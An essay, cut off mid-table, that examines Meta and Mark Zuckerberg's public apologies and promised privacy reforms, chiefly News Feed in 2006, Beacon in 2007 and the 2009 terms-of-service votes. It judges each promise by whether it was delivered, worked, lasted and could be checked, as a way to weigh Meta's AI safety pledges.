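# Meta's public apologies and promised reforms, 2006 to 2024, and what they say about its AI safety pledges

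## Meta, its apologies and how to judge a promise

Meta Platforms is an American technology company that runs Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Mark Zuckerberg launched it as Facebook in 2004, renamed it Meta in October 2021 and still leads it as chairman and chief executive. Since 2006 he has publicly apologised many times for the company's actions, usually with a promise to do better. Meta now also makes public promises about artificial intelligence, including how it will test its most capable models and decide whether to release them. These promises are hard to judge in advance, but the older ones have had years to succeed or fail, and their outcomes are evidence of how well Meta keeps its promises after public criticism fades.

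### What Meta sells

Advertisers fund Meta's apps, which most people use for free. Meta (2026) reported $201.0 billion in revenue for 2025, including $196.2 billion, or nearly 98%, from advertising. On an average day that December, 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps.

Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more ads than the year before and charged 9% more for each, which together account for the 22% rise in its advertising revenue. Meta can show more ads when more people spend more time in its apps. Prices depend partly on how hard advertisers compete for space, but advertisers will also pay more to reach people who are likely to respond, and Meta needs data about its users to identify them. The company therefore has a constant reason to want both attention and data. The business risks listed in its 2025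 results include losing users or "engagement levels", relying on advertising, and depending on "data signals" outside its control.

Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist and former programmer who has studied Facebook for years, explained in Democracy Now!'s *Facebook Doesn’t Sell Your Data. It Sells You* that the company keeps people's data and sells access to their attention, one screen at a time. She was correcting the common misunderstanding that it sells the data itself.

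Keeping some promises therefore costs Meta money. An effective privacy reform may leave it with less data, and an effective reform for teenagers may reduce the time they spend on its platforms. This is a reason to look hardest at the most expensive reforms, but it doesn't show that Meta breaks such promises, since it also stands to lose if users or regulators stop trusting it.

### Who decides

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, according to Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, reports that the company's directors and executive officers together hold 341.8 million Class B shares, or about 3.42 billion votes. corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* attributes almost the same number of votes to Zuckerberg alone. Critics put his share of all votes at 60% in a proposal printed in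 the proxy statement, and at more than 61% in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. In risk disclosures that TipRanks reproduces, Meta also warns investors that he controls a majority of the votes.

At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, a shareholder proposal to change the two-class share structure failed with 26.5% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted his shares against it, as the board recommended, roughly two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

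The board argues that the structure lets managers concentrate on the long term. Zuckerberg made the same case in a 2018 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, excerpted by MacSurfer, saying that Facebook was "a controlled company", free of the whims of short-term shareholders. When Klein asked whether this also made him less accountable, Zuckerberg conceded that the question was fair.

Zuckerberg's promises are in effect the company's, because other shareholders can't stop him from keeping a promise that loses money for years or make him keep one he has tired of. Pressure to keep his promises therefore has to come from outside the company, chiefly from courts and regulators.

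### The apologies, 2006 to 2024

Reuters published a list of Meta's apologies during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and NDTV carried it as *I Know We Can Do Better* (2018). The Associated Press published another after the Senate hearing of January 2024, and The Star carried it as *Mark Zuckerberg's long apology tour*. The New York Review of Books adds one more, from July 2018.

| Date | Occasion | What Zuckerberg said | Source |
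|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | News Feed, a running digest of friends' activity | "We really messed this one up" | NDTV |
| Late 2007 | Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought | "We simply did a bad job" | NDTV |
| Spring 2010 | Advertisers' access to user IDs | "Sometimes we move too fast" | NDTV |
| 2010 | Old private messages mocking Facebook's first users | He "absolutely" regretted them | The Star |
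| November 2011 | Privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices | "A bunch of mistakes" | NDTV |
| October 2017 | Virtual-reality tour of Puerto Rico after a hurricane | Sorry to anyone it offended | The Star |
| March and April 2018 | Cambridge Analytica, a political firm that obtained users' data | "It was my mistake" | Democracy Now! |
| July 2018 | His remarks about Holocaust denial | A further apology | The New York Review of Books |
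| January 2024 | Families of children harmed through social media | "I'm sorry for everything you've been through" | The Star |

Which statements count as apologies is partly a matter of judgment. Reuters also lists February 2009, when users objected to new terms of service, but its quotes from that month contain no apology, so the table omits it. The 2010 and 2011 statements on privacy admit fault without quite apologizing. The AP describes its own list as far from complete.

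The AP also observes that most of Zuckerberg's peers in technology prefer not to speak in public outside carefully managed product launches, while he seems to find it important to apologise in person. This is a reporter's impression, not a count, and the AP also gives the obvious alternative explanation that Facebook has had a lot to apologise for. Still, an executive who never apologises may have made the same mistakes, so silence does not prove a clean record.

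### Tufekci's argument

In the spring of 2018 Tufekci published her own list of 14 years of apologies. It began before Facebook existed, with a site where Zuckerberg had Harvard students rank one another's looks. She explained what she thought the pattern meant in Frontline's *Zeynep Tufekci* (2018), an interview for a television documentary.

She first criticizes the excuse itself. Facebook's leaders repeatedly claimed that events had blindsided them, she says, when outsiders had been pleading with them for years. Her gravest example is Myanmar. In 2013 she wrote publicly that social media would one day fuel ethnic cleansing and that she expected it to happen there. People from Myanmar took evidence of hate speech to the company. By her account, Facebook promised to hire more staff only after the United Nations and the US Congress had publicly criticized it, when the ethnic cleansing had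 already happened. Claiming to have been blindsided "isn't an apology", she wrote in a post that the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) quoted.

Each apology follows the excuse with nearly the same words about hearing people's concerns, having a responsibility and doing better. On her account, very little then happens to the company. Its profits kept rising through the scandals. Users could not easily leave because their friends and relatives were on Facebook, and American law put few limits on what the company did with their data. Managers could therefore patch whatever had drawn the complaint without changing the business model, which she regards as the source of most of the trouble. She sees the repeated apologies as a symptom of missing accountability, because Zuckerberg decides what went wrong, what would count as a remedy and whether he has done enough. She wants the public to set those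 terms through rules on what such companies may do.

She blames the company's incentives more than she blames him. It "almost doesn't matter who runs the company", she told Frontline, so long as the incentives stay as they are, and a Facebook that answered only to Wall Street might behave worse. His voting control still matters because it means he could keep an expensive promise, but the incentives are a reason to doubt that he would often want to.

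A simpler explanation, from another CJR article, is that Facebook's staff learned from the anger over News Feed that they could deny, apologise, move on and wait for everyone to get over it.

I think most readers would agree that the number of apologies proves little until one knows what came after them. A company that keeps changing products used by billions of people will offend often, and nine apologies for nine different faults could have been followed by nine successful repairs. The table also lists faults as different in seriousness as a tasteless video and an app that captured the data of 87 million people.

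The journalist Casey Newton, in *Mark Zuckerberg's 20-year mistake*, gives the strongest evidence in the company's favor, which is that it spent money to act on its promises. After 2016 Facebook spent heavily on content moderation and counterterrorism. It also created the Oversight Board, a court-like body that rules on disputes over what users may post, and had given it $280 million by September 2024. On accountability, however, Newton largely agrees with Tufekci. Congress held repeated hearings but passed no national law to regulate the company, which made it easy for the company to apologize because nothing more was required of it.

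Zuckerberg drew a different lesson and said at a live podcast recording that month, to laughter, that he was done apologising. He admitted that the company had got plenty wrong, but said it had made a "20 year mistake" by also accepting blame for things it had not caused, and that critics had responded by blaming it for more.

### Four tests for a promise

The disagreement between Tufekci and Newton is about what happened after the apologies. Most of the episodes follow the same apology-and-reform cycle. Facebook launches something, or somebody discloses something it did, and users, journalists or politicians protest. Zuckerberg apologises and promises a fix. The last stage is the follow-through, which is whatever the company then does about the promise, and it can take years.

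Four questions help in judging it:

1. Was the fix delivered, in the form and by the date the company gave?
2. Did it work?
3. Did it last?
4. Could an outsider check?

The answers can differ for the same promise. Suppose a photo-sharing company, after complaints about stalking, promises to add a setting by June that hides a user's location from strangers. It also promises to stop storing the location of anyone who turns the setting on. The company delivers the setting on 1 June. In September a researcher tries it with ten pairs of test accounts and finds that it fails in three of them, where a stranger can still read the location under a photo. The company repairs the fault, but two years later it removes the setting in a redesign.

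Journalists would have reported the promise as kept if they had looked only in June, and as broken if they had looked only after the redesign. In either case, they could not have checked the stored locations, which sit on servers that no outsider can inspect. The company may have fully kept that half of its promise, so the right verdict there is "unknown" rather than "broken". Only someone with access, such as an independent auditor or a regulator with the power to demand documents, could reach a firmer one.

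Judging whether a reform worked takes some care, because a setting can do exactly what its label says and still do little about the problem. Much depends on the default. An opt-in protection may work perfectly for the few users who find it and turn it on, while an opt-out protection reaches nearly everyone because it is on unless the user refuses it. Ease of use also matters. Tufekci, who studies Facebook professionally, told Frontline that she regularly found settings still on that she believed she had turned off.

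A company can withdraw a protection without breaking a promise, for example if it replaces the protection with a better one or never said how long it would keep the original. It matters whether the original problem came back and whether the company told anyone about the change.

Some promises are too vague to test. In 2007 Zuckerberg wrote of Beacon that "I know we can do better", which no later event could have disproved. His 2010 statement, also in the NDTV list, was far more definite. He said that within weeks Facebook would add much simpler privacy controls and an easy way to turn off all third-party services. Anyone could check whether those controls arrived, but whether they were "much simpler" was open to argument, and he didn't say how long they would stay.

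This way of judging has two limits. The first is that the record covers only episodes in which something went wrong. It leaves out launches that upset no one and promises that Meta kept without further press coverage. The apologies therefore cannot show how often Meta breaks its promises in general, and they are a poor basis for ranking Meta against rivals with fewer public controversies. They are much better evidence of how Meta behaves after a public failure, when it has promised a remedy under pressure.

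The other limit is that problems employees quietly avoided leave no trace, so no outsider can count them or give Meta proper credit for avoiding them. Tufekci, one of Facebook's loudest critics, said in the same Frontline interview that her conversations with people at the company had convinced her that it had chosen not to do a lot of the surveillance and targeting it could have done.

Both limits make the company look worse than a complete record would. Undiscovered faults make it look better, and Tufekci gave examples of how easily faults stay hidden. Facebook let advertisers exclude some ethnic groups from seeing housing ads, which is illegal in the United States, and the practice became known only because outside reporters exposed it. She also said that thousands of apps could once collect data on users' friends, and that only Facebook knew which apps had taken what.

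## The News Feed apology of 2006

In 2006 Facebook was still mainly a site for American students, with fewer than 10 million users. To find out what a friend had been doing, a user had to open that friend's profile and remember how it had looked before. Users half-jokingly called checking someone's profile often enough to spot changes "Facebook stalking", according to *Facebook Stalking* (2008), an essay on a Harvard blog.

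On 5 September Facebook launched two features, News Feed and Mini-Feed. News Feed put a running list of friends' recent actions on each user's home page, and Mini-Feed put a list of the user's own actions on their profile. Time (2006) gave examples of the stories: Sally had befriended Joan, Tim now liked The Daily Show, and John and Beth had broken up. Each story had a time stamp.

News Feed meant that more people would notice what a user did, though it gave nobody access to anything new. Jesdanun (2006) explained for the AP, in *Facebook draws heavy complaints, protests*, that a user could already have noticed that a friend had 103 friends instead of 102 and worked out who the new one was. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes told him that anything a user had hidden from a particular person would stay hidden. Erik Ornitz, a student at Brown University, pointed out to Time that everyone would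 now know he had been updating his profile at ten o'clock instead of sitting in class.

The researcher danah boyd thought this was enough to make it a privacy problem. She wrote that week that privacy is "an experience that people have, not a state of data", in a summary reprinted in Joho the Blog's *danah on Facebook and privacy* (2006). She developed the point in *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (boyd, 2008), arguing that people were mainly disturbed by a sense of exposure and invasion, since others could already have found the information with some effort.

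### The protest

Ben Parr, a junior at Northwestern University, set up a Facebook group called "Students Against Facebook News Feed" on the morning of the launch. A few hours later it had 13,000 members. According to Time, it had 284,000 the next day and more than 745,000 by Friday morning, 8 September. That was almost 8% of Facebook's 9.5 million users, a total reported in The Eagle's *Changes to Facebook prompt new privacy settings* (2006).

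Joining took one click, so the number is better evidence of how many people disliked the feature than of how strongly they disliked it. News Feed also spread the protest by showing users that their friends were joining. Zuckerberg later put the figure at about a million, in an anniversary post that domain-b's *One million threatened to quit Facebook when News Feed appeared* (2016) printed in full. He may have added up several groups, whose members would have overlapped.

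### Two replies in three days

Zuckerberg first replied on the afternoon of the launch, in a blog post titled "Calm Down. Breathe. We Hear You." He acknowledged that many users found the feeds cluttered and that some worried about who could see them. He repeated that the privacy options were unchanged, recommended the feature and announced no changes to it. The post defended the feature, though some later accounts call it an apology.

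The post's defense was accurate, but it did not address the complaint that friends now received automatically what they once had to look for. Michael Arrington, who had praised the feeds at launch, made the same defense in *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies* (2006) and added that users could already remove any story by clicking an "x" beside it. The technology blogger Robert Scoble, quoted in Internet News' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* (2006), thought a chief executive who told angry customers to calm down would only make them angrier.

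By Thursday Zuckerberg had told the AP that Facebook had failed to explain what the feature meant for its users, and that more privacy options were coming. At 2 a.m. on Friday he posted an open letter, reproduced in This Is Going to Be Big's *The Faces Have Spoken and the Book Listens*, that began "We really messed this one up." He admitted that Facebook had explained the feeds badly and had done "an even worse job of giving you control of them". He called the missing controls a big mistake and said he was sorry, but added that "apologizing isn't enough". He also thanked the protesters and said his staff had been coding for two days without a break to build a new privacy page.

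### What Facebook shipped

The privacy page went live the same day. Facebook (2006) listed the page's settings in a press release. Chen's article in Amherst College's student newspaper, *Facebook's feeds cause privacy concerns*, reported what those settings left out.

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Users could now block stories about | Removing profile information; posting on a Wall (the message board on a profile); commenting on a note or photo; posting on a discussion board; adding a friend; removing a relationship status; leaving a group or network |
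| The feeds could still report | Adding profile information; uploading photos; joining or creating groups; creating or attending events; joining networks; status updates |
| Facebook said the feeds did not publish | Pokes (a wordless greeting); private messages; whose profile or photos a user viewed; whose notes a user read; declined groups and events; rejected or removed friends |

Users could also remove the time stamps from their Mini-Feed. The settings let them block some of the most awkward stories, such as a break-up or a departure from a group. They were all opt-out, so Facebook kept sending out these stories about users who never found the settings page. Blocking a story left the underlying information on the user's profile, where friends could still look it up. This was reasonable, since the complaint was about automatic delivery.

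Users still could not turn the feeds off, the minimum that the protesters in Time's first report wanted. The AP's Friday story, published by NBC News as *User backlash prompts Facebook changes*, said that they could, and explained further down that they could "essentially" block all types of feeds. Chen's list of stories that the feeds could still publish contradicts this. She also reported that users could not unsubscribe from news about their friends, and Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed* also reports that users could not disable the feeds entirely.

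Facebook probably never took News Feed down in response to the protest, although two accounts say it did. *Privacy as information access and illusory control* (Hoadley, Xu and colleagues, 2010), the main academic study of the episode, says that Facebook removed the feature immediately, worked on it for two days and then released it again. A student article from Utah State University also reported that the protest had forced Facebook to remove it. But neither of the AP stories from that Thursday and Friday mentions a removal, which would have been the biggest news in them. Chen quoted Zuckerberg as telling a reporter that "we're not taking it down". After the apology, Teller wrote in Harvard's student newspaper, in *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent*, that the news feed "remains". Most likely, someone retelling the story mistook the two days Facebook spent coding for two days with the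 feature offline.

### The survey a month later

Hoadley and colleagues collected unusually good evidence on how users felt. A month after the launch, and more than three weeks after Facebook added the new controls, they sent a survey to 1,000 randomly selected students and employees of Pennsylvania State University. They received 290 replies and analyzed the 172 that came from current Facebook users.

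Of these users, 68% recalled their first reaction as negative, including 29% who said "very negative". When asked how they felt about the information the feeds provided, 49% were still uncomfortable to some degree, including 6% who were very uncomfortable, while 28% were neutral and 23% were comfortable. The answers to the second question were milder, but the survey can't show how much anyone's opinion changed, because the two questions measured different things and the first relied on memory.

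Most of these users (66%) recognized that the same information had been available before and had become easier to get. Some 58% thought that finding out about a friend's profile change had taken some digging before the launch, and 78% thought it was easy afterward. About 80% did not agree that they had protested partly because others did.

Hoadley and colleagues call the users' loss of control "illusory" because the rules on who could see what had not changed. That seems too strong. A user whose news had reached only three attentive friends lost something real when it began reaching all their friends, even if all of them had always been allowed to look. Hoadley and colleagues themselves conclude that users cared more about what others were likely to see than about what others could possibly see, which supports this point.

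The survey also asked what people had done about it:

- None of the respondents reported closing an account because of News Feed.
- 55.5% said they were less willing to disclose information about themselves than before, while 41.3% were about as willing.
- 49.4% had changed their privacy settings since the launch. They were more negative about the feeds than those who had not, and had more friends on the site, but updated their profiles no more often.

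The threats to leave led to few departures, at least at Penn State, though a sample of 172 could easily miss a departure rate of one percent. Users who disliked the feeds mostly stayed and became more careful. These are self-reports from one university. Fewer than a third of the people contacted replied, and those annoyed about News Feed may have been more willing to answer.

Hoadley and colleagues also warned of the opposite case, in which people feel in control while losing privacy. Chen described a possible example in the article about the new settings. Software developers could obtain a user's birthday, political views, relationship status and much else through a Facebook platform unless the user revoked permission. The News Feed protest was a response to something everyone could see on their home page, whereas users had no such prompt when their data went to developers.

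### A repair, or a lesson in waiting

On one reading, Facebook fixed a real fault quickly. That Friday, the organizers of the planned boycott called it off, and Igor Hiller, a 17-year-old student, called off a demonstration he had planned outside the company's offices. He told the AP that the controls were "a good compromise". Parr's group announced that Facebook had listened, and told members to complain again if the new options fell short, according to International Business Times. Elliott Okantey, a student whom Tortorici (2006) interviewed two weeks later, had thought the feed was a huge breach of privacy, but said it was growing on him "now that you can control the things that people see".

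The more cynical reading, from CJR, is that Facebook's staff learned to apologize and wait. Arrington had predicted something similar before the apology, when he suggested making the feeds optional because users who left would soon feel out of touch and come back. Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* (2006) reported that by October the revolt had subsided and Facebook's page views had risen by more than 40% in a month, based on figures from the web-traffic firm Alexa. Some of that rise may have come from the start of the academic year, and the number of separate visitors fell between August and September. Still, Facebook evidently lost nothing by keeping the product. Its data showed that people were using the site more, and it decided to keep the feed, according to Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook's News Feed is 10* (2016).

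The two explanations are hard to separate because Facebook added the controls within three days, before users had had time to get used to the feed. The controls probably explain why the organizers stopped so soon, since the organizers said so. They explain the wider acceptance less well, because about half of the surveyed users had changed no privacy settings. Familiarity and usefulness probably did more to win those users over. In Fortune's *What backlash Facebook is growing like mad* (2010), a journalist described the same shift from "Creepy!" to "Cool" with a later Facebook feature, and compared it to her family's first caller ID.

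Zuckerberg had apologized for launching News Feed without controls and never promised to withdraw it, so if users came to like it, keeping it did not in itself make the apology a failure. In his 2016 anniversary post, he recalled the protest as resistance to one of the "big bets" he was proud of, and mentioned neither the apology nor the controls. The risk is that company leaders who remember the protest this way could easily treat the next one as another sign that users need time, even if the next product is much worse.

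### The 2006 promise under the four tests

Facebook clearly delivered what it promised. Zuckerberg's letter linked to a finished privacy page only a day after he had announced the work.

The page gave users control over several kinds of story, but not over new photos or status updates, and nearly half of the surveyed users were still uncomfortable weeks later. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Facebook and Data Control* that Facebook should have made the feature opt-in from the beginning. Adweek's *Facebook Updates Their Mini-Feeds* reported that, after the launch, Facebook also changed a message telling users that hiding a story from their Mini-Feed would "prevent anyone from seeing it", following complaints that this was misleading.

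The third verdict, on whether the controls lasted, is "unknown". Facebook didn't say how long it would keep the individual settings, and it is unclear how long each one lasted. Zuckerberg did make one promise without a time limit, saying the page listed actions that Facebook would "never" reveal to anyone else. He also told the AP that Facebook should have offered such options from the start. Its next big launch, Beacon, a year later, can be judged by that standard.

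Outsiders could check part of this. Two friends could block a type of story and see whether it still appeared, and a student reporter could read the page and list what it omitted. Facebook said it did not publish whose profiles a user viewed, but Hughes had told the AP that Facebook's software used those views to work out which friends mattered most to the user. Users could confirm that the feed did not show this information to their friends, but they could not see what else Facebook did with it.

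## The Beacon apology of 2007

Facebook launched Beacon on 6 November 2007, fourteen months after News Feed, as part of a new advertising system. News Feed showed users what their friends did on Facebook, and Beacon added what they did on other companies' websites. Facebook's launch release (2007) listed 44 participating sites, including the video-rental chain Blockbuster, the discount retailer Overstock.com and the travel agency Travelocity. If a user booked a trip on one of these sites, the user's friends could read about it in their feeds. Story and Stone (2007) explained in *Facebook Retreats on Online Tracking* that advertisers could run ads beside these stories, so news of the trip might appear next to an ad for a hotel.

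### How Beacon worked

The best-known case is that of Sean Lane, a 28-year-old project manager in Massachusetts who bought his wife a ring on Overstock as a Christmas surprise. HeraldNet's *Facebook tweaks ad system after spoiled surprise* (2007) describes what happened. The process had four steps:

1. Lane paid for the ring on Overstock's website. Facebook recognized its users on partner sites by a cookie, a small piece of code that it had placed on their computers.
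2. Overstock's site sent Facebook a record of the purchase.
3. Beacon's design called for a pop-up box that gave the user a chance to refuse. The box disappeared by itself, and Facebook treated silence as consent.
4. Facebook showed 500 of his college classmates, 220 other contacts and his wife a headline saying that he had bought a white-gold diamond ring from Overstock.

Within two hours she messaged him to ask who the ring was for. The headline linked to Overstock's page, where she could also see that the ring was 51% off.

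The box stayed up for about 30 seconds according to EFF, a digital-rights group, or about ten seconds according to a judge's later account. Either way, it was easy to miss. Charlene Li, a technology analyst who discovered that Facebook had told her friends about her new table, told Story and Stone that she had never seen a box.

In its launch release, Facebook described an opt-in system in which users would get a prompt asking whether they wanted to share an action, and friends would see the action "if they do". The system it shipped was opt-out. Beacon did offer a privacy option from the start, which Zuckerberg had admitted News Feed should have had, but users had to notice it and opt out again for every purchase, and they could not turn off the whole feature.

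Jeff Glueck, then Travelocity's marketing chief, had praised Beacon in the launch release. He later recalled, in Digiday's *‘Reinventing advertising’*, that his team grew worried about the default, told Facebook privately that it was "not going to fly" and quietly withdrew. His account reflects well on him, but it fits Tufekci's complaint that Facebook's leaders claimed to be surprised by problems others had pointed out.

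### A small protest and a slow reply

MoveOn, a liberal campaign group, started a petition on 20 November. It called Beacon a "huge invasion of privacy" (Corbin, 2007, *More Drama For Facebook*). The petition had more than 5,000 signatures a day later (Mark, 2007, *Facebook Users Light a Beacon of Protest*) and more than 50,000 by 29 November.

Facebook executives called the protesters a marginal minority, and they were right about the numbers. On the day of the apology, *About Face(book)* (Kirkpatrick, 2007) counted 68,000 members in the protest group, about 0.1% of Facebook's 57 million users. The group against News Feed had attracted almost 8% of users.

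Chamath Palihapitiya, a Facebook vice president, told Story and Stone that users had protested against News Feed too and had come to like it. He said of new features in general that "after a while, they fall in love with them". His remark supports the cynical reading of the 2006 episode, since a senior manager was now citing that protest as a reason to wait out the next one. The comparison was also weak, because News Feed gave users news of their friends in return for the exposure, while much of the benefit of Beacon went to advertisers.

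On the evening of 29 November, Facebook changed the default so that it would publish a purchase only if the user clicked "OK", but it still refused to let users turn Beacon off altogether. Zuckerberg apologized on 5 December and released the off switch that Palihapitiya had ruled out six days earlier. Facebook took 23 days to change Beacon's default and 29 to apologize, compared with three days to add controls to News Feed.

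The protest was small, and eWeek's *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon* argued that users had little to do with Facebook's decision to give way. It argued that Facebook did so because Coca-Cola, Overstock and the clothing retailer Bluefly were stepping back. Overstock had suspended Beacon until it became opt-in. But two privacy groups were also preparing complaints to the FTC, and the press had turned hostile, so the partners were probably one cause among several.

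### Two promises in one letter

Zuckerberg's letter, which Meta still hosts under the title *Announcement*, was more candid than his 2006 letter. He admitted that Beacon's opt-out design was the problem and that the company had taken too long to fix it.

The letter contained two promises, which should be judged separately. The first concerned what friends see. People must be able to "explicitly choose what they share" and to turn Beacon off completely. The second was that if a user declined to share an action or turned Beacon off, Facebook "won't store those actions even when partners send them". Partners would therefore still send Facebook the data, and Facebook would discard it.

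### Three recipes

Facebook made the storage promise in response to an experiment. Stefan Berteau, a security researcher at the software company CA, opened an account at the recipe site Epicurious, a Beacon partner, and saved three recipes while recording what his computer sent over the network. He saved the first while logged in to Facebook and the second after closing the Facebook window without logging out. Both times the box appeared and he clicked "No thanks". Then he restarted his browser, checked that he was logged out of Facebook and saved the third, and this time no box appeared.

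All three times, his computer sent Facebook the page he was on, the action he had taken and his Facebook account name. He got similar results on a gaming site. According to IT World Canada's *CA security researcher sounds alarm on Facebook*, Facebook could identify logged-out users if they had ever ticked its "remember me" box. It also received data about the others, but without their Facebook IDs.

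Facebook had denied this. Its privacy department had told Berteau by email that Facebook could not receive information about what users did on other sites while they were logged out. When The New York Times asked Palihapitiya whether Facebook would receive information about a purchase that a user had declined to share, he answered "Absolutely not". Berteau published his results the next day. Both statements were false, though the record does not show whether the people who made them knew it.

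Facebook then confirmed the transfers and said it deleted the data. *CA Fires Another Shot Across Beacon’s Bow* prints its full explanation, which was that Facebook had to receive some information before it could tell whether the user was logged in. Berteau's colleague Ben Googins accepted that some exchange was necessary but said a fraction of the data would have been enough. He added that outsiders had "no way of knowing" what happened to the data afterward.

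The apology did not change the transfers. IT World Canada's *Facebook's Beacon will continue to track users* reported that a spokeswoman had confirmed Beacon might still collect information on logged-out users and on people who had never joined Facebook. She compared this to a web page containing a YouTube video, which is a fair description of how embedded content works, but people who had never joined had no Facebook settings they could use to refuse. Berteau praised the new controls and also asked for a prominent notice to users and a binding commitment on how Facebook would handle the data.

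### *Lane v. Facebook*

In August 2008, Sean Lane and 18 other users filed a class action against Facebook and several of its partners, suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. One of the laws they relied on forbids video-rental companies from disclosing what a customer rents and sets damages of at least $2,500.

The two sides settled in September 2009, before the judge ruled on Facebook's request to dismiss the case. Facebook denied liability but agreed to pay $9.5 million and to end Beacon, which it shut down on 21 September (*Facebook and Nielsen team up to track online ads*, The Christian Science Monitor). About $3 million was for lawyers, costs and the named plaintiffs, including $10,000 for Lane. The remaining $6.5 million or so would create a charity, the Digital Trust Foundation, to fund education about online privacy. American courts call such an award *cy pres* and allow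 it when paying the victims individually is impractical. Splitting the charity's money equally among the 3.66 million victims would have given each about $1.77.

Four class members filed objections. Frank, Schulman and colleagues (2013) set out the objectors' case to the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which also reprints the appeal ruling of September 2012. The objectors complained mainly that ordinary class members got nothing, even those who might have claimed $2,500 for a disclosed video rental, and that Facebook's director of public policy, Timothy Sparapani, sat on the foundation's three-person board.

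The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the settlement by two votes to one. Judge Hug wrote for the majority that the video claims were risky and belonged to only a fraction of the class. He found it unremarkable that Facebook had bargained for a say in how its money was spent. Judge Kleinfeld wrote in dissent that the victims had given up their claims and received nothing in return. He noted that the original complaint had covered only the few weeks of the opt-out version, but the settlement also barred claims from the much longer opt-in period.

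The judges also disagreed about whether Facebook had promised to stop. The majority thought Facebook had agreed never to revive Beacon. Kleinfeld pointed out that the agreement covered only versions "bearing the 'Beacon' name", and that the plaintiffs' own lawyer had conceded that Facebook could run the same program under another name. Kleinfeld's argument was stronger. The majority replied that without a settlement Facebook could have revived Beacon whenever it liked, which is true but does not answer his point about the name.

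The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in February 2013, with six judges dissenting, according to EPIC's *Court Denies Appeal in Cy Pres Matter Over Objection that Settlement Fails*. The Supreme Court declined to hear it that November.

The foundation's known grants don't look like the advertising for Facebook that Kleinfeld had feared it might fund. The Digital Trust Foundation (2015) reported funding privacy education for young people, research on privacy and social class, and work against digital abuse, including an online platform for victims. The University of New Hampshire's *Online Privacy Messaging Best Practices White Paper* lists one grant of $49,980. But another dissenting judge, Milan Smith, objected that teaching people to protect their data would not have helped them against Beacon, because Facebook itself had disclosed the data.

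### The product ended, the collection did not

In early 2008 Zuckerberg still told *60 Minutes* that Beacon would turn out to be "a really good thing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook retires once-embarrassing Beacon advertising system* (2009). He later called it a mistake, and Facebook named a conference room after it as a warning to staff.

Two people who dealt with Beacon at the time told Digiday that it continued in another form. Glueck said it "morphed into Facebook Connect", a later product for linking Facebook to other sites, and he thought the company had learned a lot. The privacy campaigner Jeffrey Chester said Beacon "wasn't killed" and had only changed its guise.

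The answer depends on which part of Beacon one means. Announcing people's purchases to their friends without their approval ended in November 2007. Collecting data about what they did on other sites continued, and several later episodes document it:

- In September 2011 the security consultant Nik Cubrilovic found that Facebook's cookies still sent identifying information after users logged out. Facebook promised him a fix within 24 hours, Datamation's *Facebook Vows Privacy Fix 'in 24 Hours'* (2011) reported, and he remarked that "we can only take them at their word".
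- In June 2014 Facebook said it would not honor the setting by which browsers ask sites not to track their users, because the industry had not agreed on a standard. Gruber (2014) noted that Google and Yahoo ignored it as well, while Twitter and Pinterest respected it.
- In May 2018 Facebook announced a tool for removing data that it had gathered from other sites through Like and Share buttons, according to Consumer Reports' *Facebook Clear History Tool Will Let Users Say No to Web Data* (2018). It could hardly have offered this without having kept such data.

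None of this clearly breaks the 2007 promise, which covered only Beacon. Facebook was not unusual either, since Google, AOL and Microsoft were already tracking people across the web when Beacon launched. Beacon was different mainly because users could see it. Lane learned what Overstock had sent to Facebook because Facebook published it, but Facebook did not notify people when it recorded their visits through a Like button. The page with Zuckerberg's apology now has a cookie notice requesting permission to collect information "on and off Facebook".

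### The 2007 promises under the four tests

| | Control over what friends see | No storage of refused actions |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered? | Yes, by the day of the apology | Unknown |
| Worked? | Probably, though one user disputed it | Unknown |
| Lasted? | Yes, until Beacon closed in 2009 | Unknown |
| Could an outsider check? | Yes, with a friend's help | No |

Ginger McCall, a Facebook user and one of the objectors, disputed the controls. She said Facebook had disclosed her Blockbuster rentals even after the switch to opt-in. No court ever examined her claim.

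The three unknowns all follow from the last row. Berteau could see data leave his own computer, but not what happened to it on Facebook's servers. *Lane v. Facebook* was the best chance to find out whether the deletions took place, because a lawsuit can force a company to open its records. The complaint covered both the collection and the publication of data, but the parties settled before they finished the formal exchange of evidence.

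## Privacy settings, user votes and the first federal order, 2009 to 2012

On 4 February 2009, while Beacon was still running, Facebook changed its terms of service. The Consumerist, a consumer blog, warned that the company could now use whatever people uploaded "forever, no matter what you do later", according to Scientific American's *Debate over who owns your Facebook info continues*. Zuckerberg first defended the change, as he had defended News Feed. In a post printed in full in The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's Official Response to Facebook's Change in Terms of Use* (2009), he wrote that people owned their information but that Facebook needed a license to show it to the friends they chose. He gave the example of a person who sends a message and later closes their account, and said the friend who received it would still have a copy.

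Two days later he restored the old terms and promised users "a lot of input" into new ones, as Scientific American's *Facebook does an about face--sort of--on its new terms of use* reported. The article noted that the old terms were not much different, since they also let Facebook keep archived copies of content users had removed. The following week Facebook offered users a vote.

### The user votes

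Facebook (2009) set out the rules in a press release on 26 February. It would publish proposed policy changes for comment and hold a vote if enough users commented. Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* put the threshold at 7,000 comments. The vote would bind Facebook only if more than 30% of all active users took part, then 52.5 million people. Decisions about products were exempt. Simon Davies, the director of Privacy International, applauded the plan in the same release but warned that "the devil will be in the detail".

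Facebook held three user votes. Ortutay (2009) reported the first for the AP in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the June 2012 result. Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, announced the last vote in *Our Site Governance Vote*.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
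|---|---|---|---|
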